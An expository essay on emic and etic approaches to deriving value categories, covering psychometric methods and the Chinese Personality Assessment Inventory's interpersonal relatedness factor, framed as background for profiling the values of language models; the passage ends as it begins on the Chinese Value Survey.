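# Emic and Etic Derivation of Value Categories for Profiling AI Systems

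## What emic and etic mean, and how psychologists derive categories

Emic and etic are terms from linguistics, now common across the social sciences, for two ways of describing a group of people. An emic description uses distinctions that the group's members make. An etic description uses categories that a researcher brings from outside, usually to compare several groups.

Anyone who wants to measure values has to choose between emic and etic approaches or combine them. A value profile is a set of scores, one for each heading in an organised list of values (a value taxonomy), so it can only show what those headings cover. If a list has headings for achievement and tradition but none for keeping the peace within a family, someone who cares a great deal about family peace will look indifferent to it, or perhaps score high on tradition, and the mistake will not be visible in the scores.

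Researchers now draw up such profiles for language models, mostly using value categories taken from research on people. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), they most often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human values into ten basic types. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of 225 items in English and Russian, scores models on only two axes, both from one tradition of cross-national surveys, and warns that the way these axes rank societies is open to dispute. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) relies on Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey, and notes as a limitation that scales made for people may miss features of a model's values that people do not share.

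Psychologists had this worry before language models existed, when they used tests from one country in another. They borrowed the terms "emic" and "etic" from a linguist.

### Where the terms come from

Kenneth Pike was an American linguist who also worked for a missionary organisation that translates the Bible into little-known languages, so he had a practical reason to care which sounds speakers of an unfamiliar language use to tell words apart. Phonetics describes speech sounds by how the mouth and throat make them and what an instrument can record. Phonemics identifies which differences between sounds distinguish words in a particular language.

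The two p's in the English word "paper" are different sounds. The first comes with a puff of air, and the second has almost none. English speakers seldom notice, because swapping the two sounds never changes one English word into another. In Hindi the swap can change the word, as with *pal* ("moment") and *phal* ("fruit"), which differ only in the puff of air. A phonetician would write down two sounds in both languages, but a phonemic description has one p for English and two for Hindi. A linguist can only learn the phonemic count from speakers, by finding out whether the swap makes a different word for them.

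In the 1950s Pike dropped the "phon-" from "phonemic" and "phonetic" and applied the resulting terms to behaviour in general. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020), in *Emic and etic*, retell his example of two identical statements made in parliament, one to help pass a bill and the other to stall it. An outside observer with a coding sheet would count the same act twice, while everyone in the chamber would recognize two different acts.

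Pike thought researchers have to start with the outsider's etic categories, because they have no others, and then revise them towards the distinctions that insiders draw. He admitted that this process probably never finishes. He also gave these categories no special authority, because scholars are a community too, and their etic categories are that community's emic ones. If he was right, a value theory from a psychology department is one group's way of dividing up values, though it may still be the better tool for comparing countries.

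The anthropologist Marvin Harris did much to popularise the terms, but he used them differently from Pike. In *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (1976), he argues that etic statements rest on distinctions that the community of scientific observers judges appropriate, and that they can be true even if the people concerned would reject them. When he studied cattle in southern India, farmers told him that they fed male and female calves alike, but mortality figures showed that many more male calves died. Hindu belief there forbade killing cattle, and nobody had a use for male draught animals. The farmers explained the deaths by saying that males are weaker. Harris concluded that the farmers were culling them by pulling them away from their mothers' teats. Pike would have ended the analysis with the farmers' categories, whereas Harris wanted both accounts, kept separate so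 that he could explain why they differed.

He also held that researchers can get an emic account only by questioning people, because watching them does not reveal the distinctions they draw. In a small Brazilian town he noticed children going to school in only one shoe. He asked the children and their parents and learned that siblings were sharing a pair to save money, though the natural guess was that they preferred to go barefoot. It is far from obvious who could answer such questions for a language model.

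Some scholars use "emic" to mean "peculiar to one culture" and "etic" to mean "universal". Harris objected to this usage, and Morris, Leung and colleagues (1999) make much the same complaint in *Views from Inside and Outside*, because a category can fit only one culture and still mean nothing to its members. A category is emic if it records the distinctions that members of the culture make themselves.

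### From imposed to derived categories

John Berry, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, adapted Pike's terms for cross-cultural psychology in 1969. Twenty years later, in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, he turned Pike's idea into a sequence of steps to try to reconcile researchers who study one culture intensively with those who compare many. The word "justice" illustrates these steps well, and most of the material for this example comes from Morris and colleagues.

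A North American researcher studying justice at work may well go into a Japanese firm assuming the equity rule, the principle that rewards should be proportional to contributions. The researcher translates a questionnaire about the rule and hands it out. The equity rule is then an imposed etic, a category made in one culture and applied to another on the untested assumption that it fits. Employees will answer the questions, and their answers will produce an average score, whether or not they have proportional reward in mind when they call a manager fair.

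In the emic step, the researcher finds out what people in the other culture do have in mind. Morris and colleagues suggest that a study of Japanese workplaces might need different notions, such as *amae* (roughly, counting on the indulgence of someone close) and *gimu* (obligation). An employee could receive the pay that the equity rule prescribes and still feel wronged because a superior has failed in an obligation. The researcher then removes from the original category whatever cannot be measured in the same way in both places. What remains is a derived etic. For justice, it might be as general as "people get what others owe them", where what is owed and why depend on the culture. Berry's researcher tests explanations across cultures only after this step, using only the remaining categories.

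The procedure's weakness is that it drops categories that not every group shares. If *amae* has no North American counterpart, it is left out, so a derived list can be fair to every group and still omit what one of them cares about most. In Berry's own textbook, *Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Berry, Poortinga and colleagues (2002) offer a partial answer. They describe a loop in which emic work feeds the shared list and also identifies what is specific to each culture. They also admit that the literature offers little help to anyone who wants an empirical procedure for telling the emic from the etic. He and van de Vijver (2017), in *Choosing an adequate design and analysis in cross-cultural personality research*, favour a combined emic-etic approach, which usually means building categories from local material and then testing them jointly with imported ones. They acknowledge that no settled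 procedure exists for merging interview evidence with statistical evidence when the two point to different lists.

Berry's steps correspond fairly well to the goals that Berry and colleagues set for their whole field. The first goal is to transport a hypothesis from the researcher's own culture, such as the idea that adolescence is normally a time of storm and stress, and test whether it holds elsewhere. Scoring a language model on Schwartz's ten types is a transport exercise in this sense. If the hypothesis fails, the researcher learns little beyond the fact that it failed, and if it holds, the other culture may still have important features that nobody thought to ask about. The second goal is therefore to explore, which means looking for variation outside the researcher's own experience even when the transported idea has done well. The last goal is to integrate the results of testing and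 exploring into a psychology that covers more of humanity.

Not everyone wants to integrate emic and etic approaches. Relativists, who hold that behaviour only makes sense in a culture's own terms, almost never compare cultures. Morris and colleagues also quote a political objection from Joanne Martin, a writer on organisational culture, that a marginal tradition loses its power to object when a dominant one absorbs it. The loss of *amae* in the filter may make this objection more persuasive. But researchers can't tell whether two groups differ by using a value list that doesn't apply to both. Since the purpose of profiling AI systems is usually to compare them, keeping emic and etic approaches completely separate seems too limiting.

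### Finding categories with numbers

Emic research often uses long conversations and etic research often uses questionnaires, but emic research can also use surveys and statistics. Researchers gather statements from members of the culture, turn them into questionnaire items, ask many people how far each item applies to them, and look at which items correlate.

The standard tool for the last step is factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measures by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. An invented example has four items: "I give way to keep the peace", "I return favours", "I visit relatives at festivals" and "I enjoy loud parties". Suppose a factor analysis links them to one factor with strengths of .7, .6, .5 and .1. These strengths are called loadings and normally lie between -1 and 1. With a single factor, the square of a loading is the share of an item's variation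 that the factor accounts for, so this factor accounts for 49% of the variation in giving way and 1% of the variation in enjoying parties. The product of two items' loadings is the correlation that the factor predicts between them: .7 × .6 = .42 for giving way and returning favours, but only .07 for giving way and enjoying parties. Factor analysis starts with the observed correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce them.

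Factor analysis takes a good deal of judgment. The analyst decides how many factors to keep, usually rotates the solution to make it easier to read, and then names the factors. A factor that ties the first three items together could be called "harmony", "family duty" or "conventionality", and the calculation does not determine which. More importantly, factor analysis can only group the items that somebody wrote. If the questionnaire has no questions about favours and relatives, no amount of data will produce a factor for them. The imported list has the same defect, but the omission happens one step earlier, where it is harder to see.

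Once a researcher has a group of items, the usual check on whether they belong together is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. For items on a common scale it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where *k* is the number of items and *r̄* is the average correlation between them. The first three items above have predicted correlations of .42, .35 and .30, an average of about .36, which gives an alpha of about .62. Many researchers would want at least .70. But alpha also rises with length: add nine more items that correlate just as modestly and it reaches about .87, although no single item has improved. A high alpha therefore shows that a scale gives consistent scores. It does not show that the items measure one thing, let alone the thing in the scale's name.

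To compare factors across groups, researchers often use Tucker's congruence coefficient. They run the same items in both groups, list the loadings on the factor in each (*x* in one group, *y* in the other), and compute

$$\phi = \frac{\sum xy}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 \, \sum y^2}}$$

Suppose the loadings are (.7, .6, .5, .1) in one group and (.6, .7, .4, .2) in the other. The products are .42, .42, .20 and .02, which sum to 1.06. The squares sum to 1.11 and 1.05, and the square root of the product of those sums is about 1.08. Dividing 1.06 by 1.08 gives about .98. Berry and colleagues report that researchers disagree about the lower limit for calling two factors similar but often use .90.

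That limit is fairly easy to reach. If all four items load .4 in another group, enjoying loud parties belongs to the factor as much as giving way does, and most people would call that a different factor. Yet its coefficient with the first group is .90. The coefficient tends to be high when every loading is positive, so with only a few items it helps to look at the loadings themselves.

### When scores can be compared

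Similar factors are the beginning of a comparison. To go further it helps to write down what a questionnaire answer is supposed to be made of, leaving out random error:

$$\text{answer} = a + b \times \text{standing on the value}$$

Here *b* is how steeply answers rise with a person's standing on the value, and *a* is the expected answer when that standing is zero. Psychologists define levels of measurement equivalence by how much of this equation is the same across groups.

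Construct equivalence means that the items tap the same underlying thing in each group. Without it there is nothing to compare. Metric equivalence adds that *b* is the same, so a step on the scale has the same size everywhere, while *a* may differ. Temperatures in Celsius and in kelvin are like this: a rise of ten degrees is the same rise on both, but 20 on one is nowhere near 20 on the other. A researcher with metric equivalence can ask whether the gap between young and old is wider in one country than in another, and cannot ask which country scores higher overall. For that both *a* and *b* must match, which is scalar equivalence. (The textbook by Berry and colleagues calls the levels structural, measurement unit and full score equivalence.)

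Scalar equivalence is the hardest to establish, and the tools described so far can't detect when it is missing. If people in one country, out of politeness or habit, circle a number half a point higher on every question, their average will be half a point higher even if their values are no different. Adding a constant to everyone's scores doesn't change any correlation, so the loadings, alpha and the congruence coefficient don't change either. Larger samples make it more likely that the shift will be mistaken for a real difference in values. If the shift is a quarter of a standard deviation, a comparison of 100 people per group has roughly a two in five chance of producing a statistically significant difference, and a comparison of 1,000 per group is practically certain to produce one. Berry and colleagues warn that extra data only raise the researcher's confidence in the wrong conclusion.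 This matters for language models because a researcher can draw thousands of answers from one in an afternoon.

Whatever spoils equivalence goes by the name of bias, and He and van de Vijver sort it by where it enters.

Construct bias arises when a concept means different things in different cultures. The usual example is filial piety, the virtue of being a good son or daughter to one's parents. Berry and colleagues take it from the psychologist David Ho, who argued that the idea covers a much broader range of behaviour in China than in Western countries. A Western questionnaire might ask about affection, respect and care in old age, while a Chinese respondent may think as readily of carrying on the family line or honouring ancestors. Even a perfect translation would lack items on these. Berry and colleagues conclude that no common scale is possible when a concept's content differs between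 two cultures. He and van de Vijver would let researchers compare the parts that overlap, as long as they report that the rest is missing. They also propose a more ambitious remedy, in which teams in each culture independently build their own instrument and then give all the instruments to participants in every culture.

Method bias comes from how the researcher collects the data, for example when samples differ in education, respondents are unused to multiple-choice forms, an interviewer makes them nervous, or they habitually circle high numbers. It tends to shift all the scores at once, so a researcher can easily mistake it for a real difference between cultures. Researchers disagree about whether to correct for answering habits, because a tendency to give agreeable answers may be part of a respondent's personality, and a correction may remove it from the scores.

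Item bias affects only particular questions, which people who hold a value equally strongly answer differently because of where they come from. Similarly, a general knowledge test that asks for the capital of France favours the French. The cause is often wording. A literal translation of "comparing apples and oranges" will puzzle speakers of languages that use different fruit in the same saying. Analysts can usually spot such an item, because answers to it don't fit the pattern of answers to related items, and drop it. If they have to drop many items, the more likely explanation is that the concept itself differs between the groups.

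Berry and colleagues define bias as a property of the conclusions drawn from a questionnaire, not of the questionnaire itself. The same answers may support a claim about which values go together in a country but not a claim that the country holds those values more strongly than its neighbour. Readers of a value profile are usually inclined to draw both kinds of conclusion.

### Traits and values

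Most of these methods were developed around personality tests, and a personality trait differs from a value. A trait is a lasting tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way. A value is something a person considers important and uses to judge goals and actions. Someone may value order but live in a mess, or be punctual by temperament but think punctuality unimportant. "Harmony" can describe people who seldom quarrel (a trait) or people who think quarrels are worth avoiding (a value), including some who are bad at avoiding them.

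Researchers can use the same statistical methods, including factor analysis and checks on equivalence, for traits and values, because they infer both from people's answers. But if personality ratings in some culture yield a dimension that imported lists lack, a study of values there would not necessarily yield a new one too. The Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory, for example, draws largely on Chinese material but measures traits, so its dimensions may not have counterparts among values.

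## The Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory and its interpersonal relatedness factor

Psychologists in Hong Kong and Beijing built the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory (CPAI), a questionnaire, in the early 1990s with a combined emic-etic approach. They wrote its scales from Chinese descriptions of people, and later gave those scales and a leading American personality test to the same respondents. One group of Chinese scales, about harmony, favours and face, had no counterpart in the American test, and the team calls it interpersonal relatedness. Psychologists still disagree about whether it is a dimension of personality that Western tests had missed.

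### Building the inventory

In the 1980s Chinese psychologists mostly used translated Western tests, and the scores could mislead them. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's history of the project gives the example of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, an American questionnaire for detecting mental disorders. Under American norms it would label some healthy Chinese people as depressed or schizophrenic, because people brought up to be modest and restrained tend to agree with statements that the American scoring counts as symptoms. Fanny Cheung in Hong Kong and Weizhen Song in Beijing had both worked on adapting that questionnaire, and in 1990 they decided to build a new one from Chinese material.

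Their team collected descriptions of personality from contemporary Chinese novels, proverbs and the research literature. They also asked people in the street to describe themselves and professionals to describe others. They sorted the results by judgment, before any statistical analysis, into 38 groups, 26 for normal personality and 12 for clinical problems, and wrote 20 to 30 yes-or-no items for each. Chinese junior high school teachers then checked that the language was simple enough, and a small group of readers from the mainland and Hong Kong checked that the items sounded natural and made sense in their lives.

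The team gave the 906-item trial version to 1,167 adults in mainland China and 580 in Hong Kong. They dropped items that correlated poorly with the rest of their scale, and items that over 90% or under 10% of people agreed with, since those hardly separate one person from another. They kept some of these lopsided items to detect careless respondents, because someone who gives the rare answer to several of them is probably not reading. They also merged scales that correlated highly with each other. Merging is sensible for a test, but it can erase a distinction that speakers make, because two distinct ideas can go together in most people.

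This left 22 personality scales. To find out what scores were normal, the team used responses to the revised inventory from 2,444 people, 1,998 on the mainland and 446 in Hong Kong, after discarding 118 careless respondents. *Indigenous Chinese Personality Constructs* (Cheung, Leung, et al., 2001) reports an average alpha of .69 for the personality scales on the mainland and .70 in Hong Kong, about the usual minimum for acceptable reliability.

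### Six local scales and four factors

Six of the scales cover things that the team thought mattered to Chinese people and that imported tests left out. Harmony means peace of mind, contentment and the avoidance of conflict with others. Ren qing is the exchange of favours and affection according to unwritten rules. One of its items is that returning money is easier than returning favours, so it is best not to owe favours. Face concerns gaining and keeping social standing, and one item is whether the respondent would borrow money to buy a friend a decent gift.

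The thrift scale contrasts saving and careful spending with spending for pleasure. The modernization scale measures attitudes to traditional Chinese beliefs and how much people have changed along with their society. The Ah-Q mentality scale is named after the hero of a satirical Lu Xun story, who convinces himself that each humiliation is a victory. High scorers rationalise their failures, blame others and belittle other people's achievements.

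A factor analysis of all 22 scales gave four factors, which together explained 59% of the variation. The team called them dependability, Chinese tradition, social potency (leadership, boldness and sociability) and individualism. Most of the local scales loaded on Chinese tradition. Ren qing loaded .73, harmony .71, face .55 and thrift .49, while modernization (−.57) and flexibility (−.60) loaded negatively. People who score low on flexibility dislike uncertainty and insist on detailed plans.

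Face loaded almost as strongly on dependability (−.54) as on Chinese tradition, and people who worried a lot about face tended to be less dependable. Ah-Q mentality loaded evenly on Chinese tradition and individualism. The team analyzed the mainland and Hong Kong samples separately and found an average factor congruence of .88, slightly below the usual standard of .90. They judged this close enough to pool the samples.

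### A factor that the Big Five lack

The main rival to any such list was the five-factor model, or Big Five, which scores a person on five traits: neuroticism (proneness to distress), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Its best-known questionnaires are the NEO inventories of the American psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, which divide each trait into six narrower facets. If the five traits cover personality everywhere, a Chinese inventory should measure nothing outside them.

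Cheung and colleagues tested this with 279 students in Beijing and Guangzhou, who answered both questionnaires, a total of 592 items. The researchers then analysed the 22 Chinese scales and the 30 NEO facets together. They tried solutions with four to seven factors and chose six.

Four of the six factors mixed Chinese scales with NEO facets and closely resembled neuroticism, conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion. Another factor contained only NEO facets, chiefly openness to feelings (.74), to beauty (.69) and to fantasy (.54). The last contained only Chinese scales: ren qing (.59), harmony (.57), Ah-Q mentality (.57), face (.56) and a preference for logic over emotion (.53), with negative loadings for optimism (−.63) and flexibility (−.58). No NEO facet loaded above .21 on it. This was largely the earlier Chinese tradition factor without thrift and modernization, and the team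 renamed it interpersonal relatedness because it centred on dealings with other people.

The name "interpersonal relatedness" makes the factor sound somewhat more positive than it is. A person with a high score is considerate and careful about favours, but is also likely to be pessimistic, defensive and rigid.

The six-factor solution also depended on the researchers' choices. Six factors explained 50% of the variation and five explained 47%, and interpersonal relatedness accounted for only 4%. A sample of 279 is small for 52 scales. When the researchers asked for five factors, the interpersonal relatedness factor split up. Harmony joined conscientiousness, face and Ah-Q mentality joined anxiety and depression, and ren qing did not clearly belong to any factor. Cheung and colleagues preferred six factors because the result was easier to interpret, which is a common reason in factor analysis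 but not a strong one.

A reviewer of their paper suggested that the scales might correlate only because "yes" raises the score on most of their items, so people who tend to say yes to anything would score high on all of them. The team answered that other scales with the same slant, such as leadership and self-orientation, should then have joined the factor too. But leadership loaded .40 on the factor and self-orientation .30, which weakens this argument. The team's better evidence is a later study in which they reversed the direction of half the items and found that neither the average scores nor the correlations among the scales changed.

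### Managers in Guangzhou, students in Hawaii

The analysis of the students was exploratory, so it grouped the measures by how they correlated, without a grouping set beforehand. Cheung and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis on two more samples: 372 managers on training courses in Guangzhou, and 273 undergraduates in Hawaii, who answered in English. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher first states which measure belongs to which factor, then checks how well that model reproduces the observed correlations.

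Everyone took the 60-item version of the NEO questionnaire and four Chinese scales that the team regarded as the core of the factor: harmony, ren qing, face and flexibility. The researchers randomly divided the items for each Big Five trait into three sets. The resulting 15 sets and the four Chinese scales made 19 measures, with 171 correlations among them. Fitting a six-factor model to these correlations means adjusting 34 parameters, namely 19 loadings and the 15 correlations among the factors. The five-factor model, which placed face under neuroticism, flexibility under openness, and harmony and ren qing under agreeableness, needed only 29.

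| Sample | Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | Comparative fit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Six factors | 361.2 | 137 | .86 |
| Managers | Five factors | 459.8 | 142 | .80 |
| Hawaii | Six factors | 400.5 | 137 | .84 |
| Hawaii | Five factors | 487.5 | 142 | .80 |

Chi-square measures the mismatch between model and data, so lower is better. The degrees of freedom are the 171 correlations minus the number of parameters the model estimates. If the five extra parameters in the six-factor model were useless, they would lower chi-square by about 5. They lowered it by 99 for the managers and 87 for the students, so adding a sixth factor clearly improved the fit over this five-factor model.

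Neither model fit well, however. The comparative fit index is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that treats all the measures as unrelated, and researchers usually ask for at least .90. Some leniency is fair. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Short Forms of the Cross-Cultural (Chinese) Personality Assessment Inventory* that in confirmatory models a measure cannot relate to more than one factor, and that models of individual items hardly ever reach an acceptable fit, even for well-established questionnaires. But the poor fit means that six factors left a good deal unexplained, and a third arrangement might do better.

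The five-factor model used for comparison in the managers' sample was also flawed, because Cheung and colleagues had based its arrangement of scales on the Hawaiian results. Among the managers, flexibility was almost unrelated to openness (a standardised coefficient of −.02) but strongly related to conscientiousness (−.54). All four Chinese scales were related to conscientiousness in that sample, yet the model assigned none of them to that factor. A five-factor model designed for Chinese respondents might have come closer to the fit of the six-factor model.

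The researchers also ran exploratory analyses limited to five factors, and the two samples gave different results. Among the managers, harmony, ren qing and face still formed their own factor, with loadings from .66 to .70, while agreeableness split between the neuroticism and extraversion factors. In the Hawaiian sample, the Big Five remained intact and the Chinese scales were spread among them. This happened even though the sample was fairly favorable to finding a Chinese factor, since at least 167 of the 273 students had an Asian background. Cheung and colleagues acknowledged that Hawaii is not typical of Western culture.

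### How much the Big Five already explain

If the Big Five could predict a person's harmony score accurately, the harmony scale would be redundant. Cheung and colleagues therefore used the five traits to predict each of the four core scales. The table gives R squared, the share of the variation in a scale that the five traits together explain, and alpha for the two samples in which they reported it for each scale.

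| Scale | R squared, Chinese students | R squared, managers | Alpha, managers | R squared, Hawaii | Alpha, Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | .30 | .08 | .69 | .14 | .61 |
| Ren qing | .15 | .08 | .55 | .14 | .54 |
| Face | .14 | .13 | .67 | .35 | .65 |
| Flexibility | .13 | .31 | .49 | .20 | .61 |

Eight of the twelve values of R squared are .15 or lower, so the Big Five leave most of the variation in these scales unexplained. Some of that variation is noise, which no set of traits could explain. Alpha is a rough estimate of the share of a scale's variation that is consistent, so dividing R squared by alpha estimates how much of the consistent part the Big Five explain. This is .31 / .49, or about 63%, for flexibility among the managers, and about 54% for face in Hawaii. Harmony and ren qing overlap much less with the Big Five, at 12% and 15% among the managers and 23% and 26%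 in Hawaii. These figures are probably too low, because the Big Five scores also contain noise.

The case for a factor beyond the Big Five rests mainly on the harmony and ren qing scales. Independence from the Big Five is not enough to establish one, because a scale about playing chess would probably also be independent without measuring a dimension of personality. The scales also have to correlate with one another and predict something of interest.

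The Big Five traits that predicted the Chinese scales varied from sample to sample. Cheung and colleagues took this as evidence that the interpersonal relatedness factor is independent of the Big Five, since no fixed combination of those traits could replace it. The variation may also be a sign of construct bias. Conscientiousness predicted harmony among the Chinese students (.35) and the managers (.23), but not in Hawaii (.03), perhaps because the translated scale measures something slightly different there.

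### What it predicts

A measure's incremental validity is the accuracy it adds to existing measures. Cheung and colleagues review several studies of the CPAI's incremental validity. In one, harmony and ren qing items helped to predict students' filial piety beyond what the Big Five predicted. In another, items from the four core scales helped to predict how far Chinese managers relied on gentle persuasion to influence others. The university also lists studies of the job rank of business students, the customer orientation of hotel employees and the leadership of senior executives. Church, a psychologist outside the team, has called the CPAI one of the few local inventories to show incremental validity.

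*A Combined Emic-Etic Approach to Personality* (Fan, Cheung and colleagues, 2011) reports that the interpersonal relatedness factor adds explanatory power in Western as well as Asian cultures. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026), a review of 233 publications, gives the revised inventory its highest grade for incremental validity, which requires a scale to explain at least 15 percentage points more of an outcome than comparable scales do. The review also reports a study of adolescents in which harmony added only a little to the prediction of life satisfaction.

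Some of these predictions are less impressive than they seem. In one harmony item, respondents report whether they strongly support the principle that all things prosper when a family lives in harmony, so a scale that includes it is almost bound to predict filial piety. Self-report is another problem. In a study of students working on group projects, those who scored higher on the Chinese items were less inclined to stay silent, but the correlation was −.60 when students rated themselves and only −.26 when other people rated them.

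The published items also show that the inventory mixes traits and values more than its name suggests. Two of the four sample items for harmony describe the respondent, as someone who keeps a peaceful frame of mind and someone who takes care not to offend people. The other two state principles for the respondent to agree or disagree with, the one about families and another that tolerating everything is a virtue. A value category for harmony can start from items like these last two, although the CPAI combines them with the trait items in one score.

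### The missing openness factor

The joint analysis of the students had also revealed a gap in the CPAI, because none of its scales belonged to the openness factor. Cheung and colleagues suggested that openness may not stand out when Chinese people describe one another, or that the inventory's developers may have overlooked it, perhaps because they thought of it as intellect and not as personality. They concluded that if Chinese researchers had dominated personality psychology and the CPAI had been their main tool, the leading theory would include interpersonal relatedness, have no openness factor, and merge conscientiousness with agreeableness.

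The imported idea of openness also fit imperfectly. Among the same students, the alphas for two openness facets, openness to new activities and to different values, were .10 and .29, so the items within each facet barely correlated with one another. Yet the managers' answers to the shorter NEO questionnaire formed a clear openness factor. The CPAI had produced no such factor because it had hardly any items on openness.

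To fill the gap, the team reviewed the literature, held interviews and focus groups, and wrote six openness scales from what Chinese people told them. Cheung, Cheung and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance of openness as a personality dimension in Chinese culture*, added these scales to a revised inventory, the CPAI-2, and gave it to 1,911 adults in mainland China and Hong Kong. No separate openness factor appeared. Four of the new scales, for novelty, diversity, divergent thinking and aesthetics, loaded on the social potency factor with leadership and extraversion. One of the other two loaded on interpersonal relatedness, and the other on accommodation, the new name for the individualism factor.

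The university concludes that openness may not be a separate dimension of Chinese personality. But when 1,094 Chinese college students took the CPAI-2 together with the 60-item NEO questionnaire, four of the new scales loaded on the NEO's openness factor. These results may be compatible because a factor emerges only when the pool contains enough closely related measures. Four scales among 28 would load with the nearest large group, but could form their own factor when analyzed with the NEO's openness items. Whether interpersonal relatedness emerges as a factor also depends on which other measures are included, as the two joint analyses of students and managers showed.

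Accounts of that 2008 study disagree about whether interpersonal relatedness formed its own factor. The university and Zhou and colleagues, whose paper Cheung co-wrote, describe six factors, with interpersonal relatedness separate from the Big Five. Yik, Sze and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Chinese Personality*, describe five, the last of which combined interpersonal relatedness and dependability items with some of the NEO's conscientiousness items. The 2008 team ran more than one joint analysis, so each account may describe a different solution. The five-factor version would fit the managers' results from 2001, where conscientiousness was related to all four core scales. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding, in a sample of 330 people, that interpersonal relatedness correlated more with conscientiousness (.43) than with any other Big Five trait.

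The revision also changed which scales make up the factor. Face, one of the four core scales of 2001, now belongs to dependability. Thrift and traditionalism (the old modernization scale with a new name) are back in interpersonal relatedness, along with harmony, ren qing, a scale called discipline and the new scale for social sensitivity. Discipline seems to be the old flexibility scale reversed, since the other scales account for the rest of the original 22. Studies from before and after the revision therefore use the same factor name for somewhat different sets of scales. The adolescent version of 2005 drops thrift because the team thought it mattered little to that generation, which shows that categories taken from a culture can go out of date as the culture changes.

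### Beyond China

The interpersonal relatedness factor came from Chinese novels and proverbs, but researchers have found it almost everywhere they have looked. Using the English version, they have recovered the inventory's four factors among Chinese Singaporeans, white American students and a mixed group of Chinese, Malay and Indian Singaporeans. Lin and Church did the same in 2004 among Chinese Americans and European Americans. In a Dutch and a Romanian sample, the four-factor structure did not hold up well, but interpersonal relatedness was still a distinct factor. Sheppard and colleagues report the same pattern from South Africa, where respondents also had trouble with negations, unfamiliar words and ideas with different local connotations.

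Because of such results, the team renamed the inventory the Cross-Cultural (Chinese) Personality Assessment Inventory. They suggest that the factor also exists in non-Chinese societies but matters less to daily life there, especially in individualistic ones, and that Western psychologists therefore paid it little attention. If they are right, interpersonal relatedness is an emic category found in more than one culture.

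The evidence that the interpersonal relatedness factor replicates across cultural groups is uneven. One comparison of Chinese, Chinese American, European American, Korean and Japanese respondents found congruence coefficients of .89 to .97 for interpersonal relatedness and accommodation. But the researchers used Procrustes rotation, which tends to produce high coefficients because it rotates each group's solution to match a target as closely as possible before the comparison. Lin and Church also applied a stricter confirmatory approach to the CPAI scales and NEO facets together, and according to Zhou and colleagues the model did not fit well.

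### The Big Five in Hong Kong

Meanwhile, the Big Five structure has replicated well in Chinese samples. Yik and colleagues gave Chinese translations of the NEO inventories to three groups of Hong Kong undergraduates (913, 299 and 403 people). In the newest version, the NEO-PI-3, all 30 facets loaded most strongly on their intended traits. Congruence with the American factors ranged from .93 to .97.

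This is good evidence that the five traits exist in Hong Kong, but it cannot show that they are complete, because the NEO inventories have no items about ren qing. Cheung and colleagues had made this objection in 2001, and Yik and colleagues call their own design imposed etic and mention the criticism that such designs overlook Chinese concepts. Their statistics for the older NEO version were also consistent with five, six or seven factors, and they chose five as the easiest to interpret, much as the CPAI team had chosen six.

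Other studies that include Chinese material have found different numbers of factors. In 1993 Yik and Bond combined imported Big Five scales with items from Chinese written sources and found eight. Wang and Cui's 2003 Chinese inventory has seven, including one called human relationships. Researchers who start from the same culture can evidently arrive at different lists of factors, which weakens any claim that any one list is simply how Chinese people see personality.

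Yik and colleagues had 299 bilingual students answer the same questionnaire in both English and Chinese, then checked whether the loadings and intercepts matched. The CPAI researchers have not done this. All but two of the facets had matching loadings, and all but four had matching intercepts, so most scores were comparable across the languages. The students described themselves as more neurotic, agreeable and conscientious in Chinese than in English. Since the same people answered both times, at least some differences between groups who answer in different languages probably come from the language.

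### Short forms and missing comparisons

The CPAI-2 has 541 items. Its personality scales alone have 298 and take about half an hour to complete. Zhou and colleagues used the answers of 11,137 people in seven Chinese provinces to make two short forms, a 56-item version with two items from each of the 28 personality scales and a 28-item version with one from each. They recovered the four factors in both versions.

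Interpersonal relatedness was the least internally consistent of the four factors, with an alpha of .72 in the longer form and .59 in the shorter. The .72 was the highest among 1,458 possible combinations of items, which averaged .68. The researchers then used the same respondents to confirm the factors, so a fresh sample would probably give somewhat weaker results. The 56-item version reached an acceptable fit only after they allowed 29 pairs of items to correlate for reasons outside the four factors. They defend the low alpha by arguing that a few items covering thrift, harmony and ren qing can't be very uniform. The full inventory isn't very uniform either, as the Chinese University of Hong Kong gives a median alpha of .63 for the personality scales of the CPAI-2.

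Zhou and colleagues showed that both short forms measure men and women equivalently, with equal intercepts. They did not test equivalence across cultures, and it seems that no one has done so for any version. Sheppard and colleagues searched 31 articles that used the inventory and found no cross-cultural tests of measurement equivalence for its personality scales. They also found that the scales are less reliable abroad, with low internal consistency in several American and Singaporean samples. They advise against using the original CPAI to compare cultures and rate the CPAI-2 "maybe", mainly for research in East Asia or on traditional relationships. Among trait questionnaires, they gave a "yes" only to the longer NEO inventories, which reached scalar equivalence across 23 cultures for every trait except openness.

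This matters most for average scores. Lin and Church reported that less acculturated Asian Americans scored higher on interpersonal relatedness than more acculturated Asian Americans and European Americans. This is the expected result, and it may be true. But Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers made all such comparisons without first establishing equivalence, so differences in how the groups answer questionnaires could produce the same gap. Sheppard and colleagues mostly searched English-language work from 2004 to 2024, so they may have missed a suitable test published in Chinese.

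## The Chinese Value Survey and values found in dictionaries

In the 1970s the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires about work values from IBM employees in 40 countries. He averaged the answers by country and found four dimensions on which national cultures differ: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance (how uneasy ambiguity makes them), individualism versus collectivism, and masculinity versus femininity (roughly, competition versus care). Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, had given students in nine countries a list of 36 values. The American psychologist Milton Rokeach had compiled the list, partly from interviews in Michigan. At Hofstede's suggestion Bond also averaged his data by country, and he found four dimensions, each correlated with one of Hofstede's.

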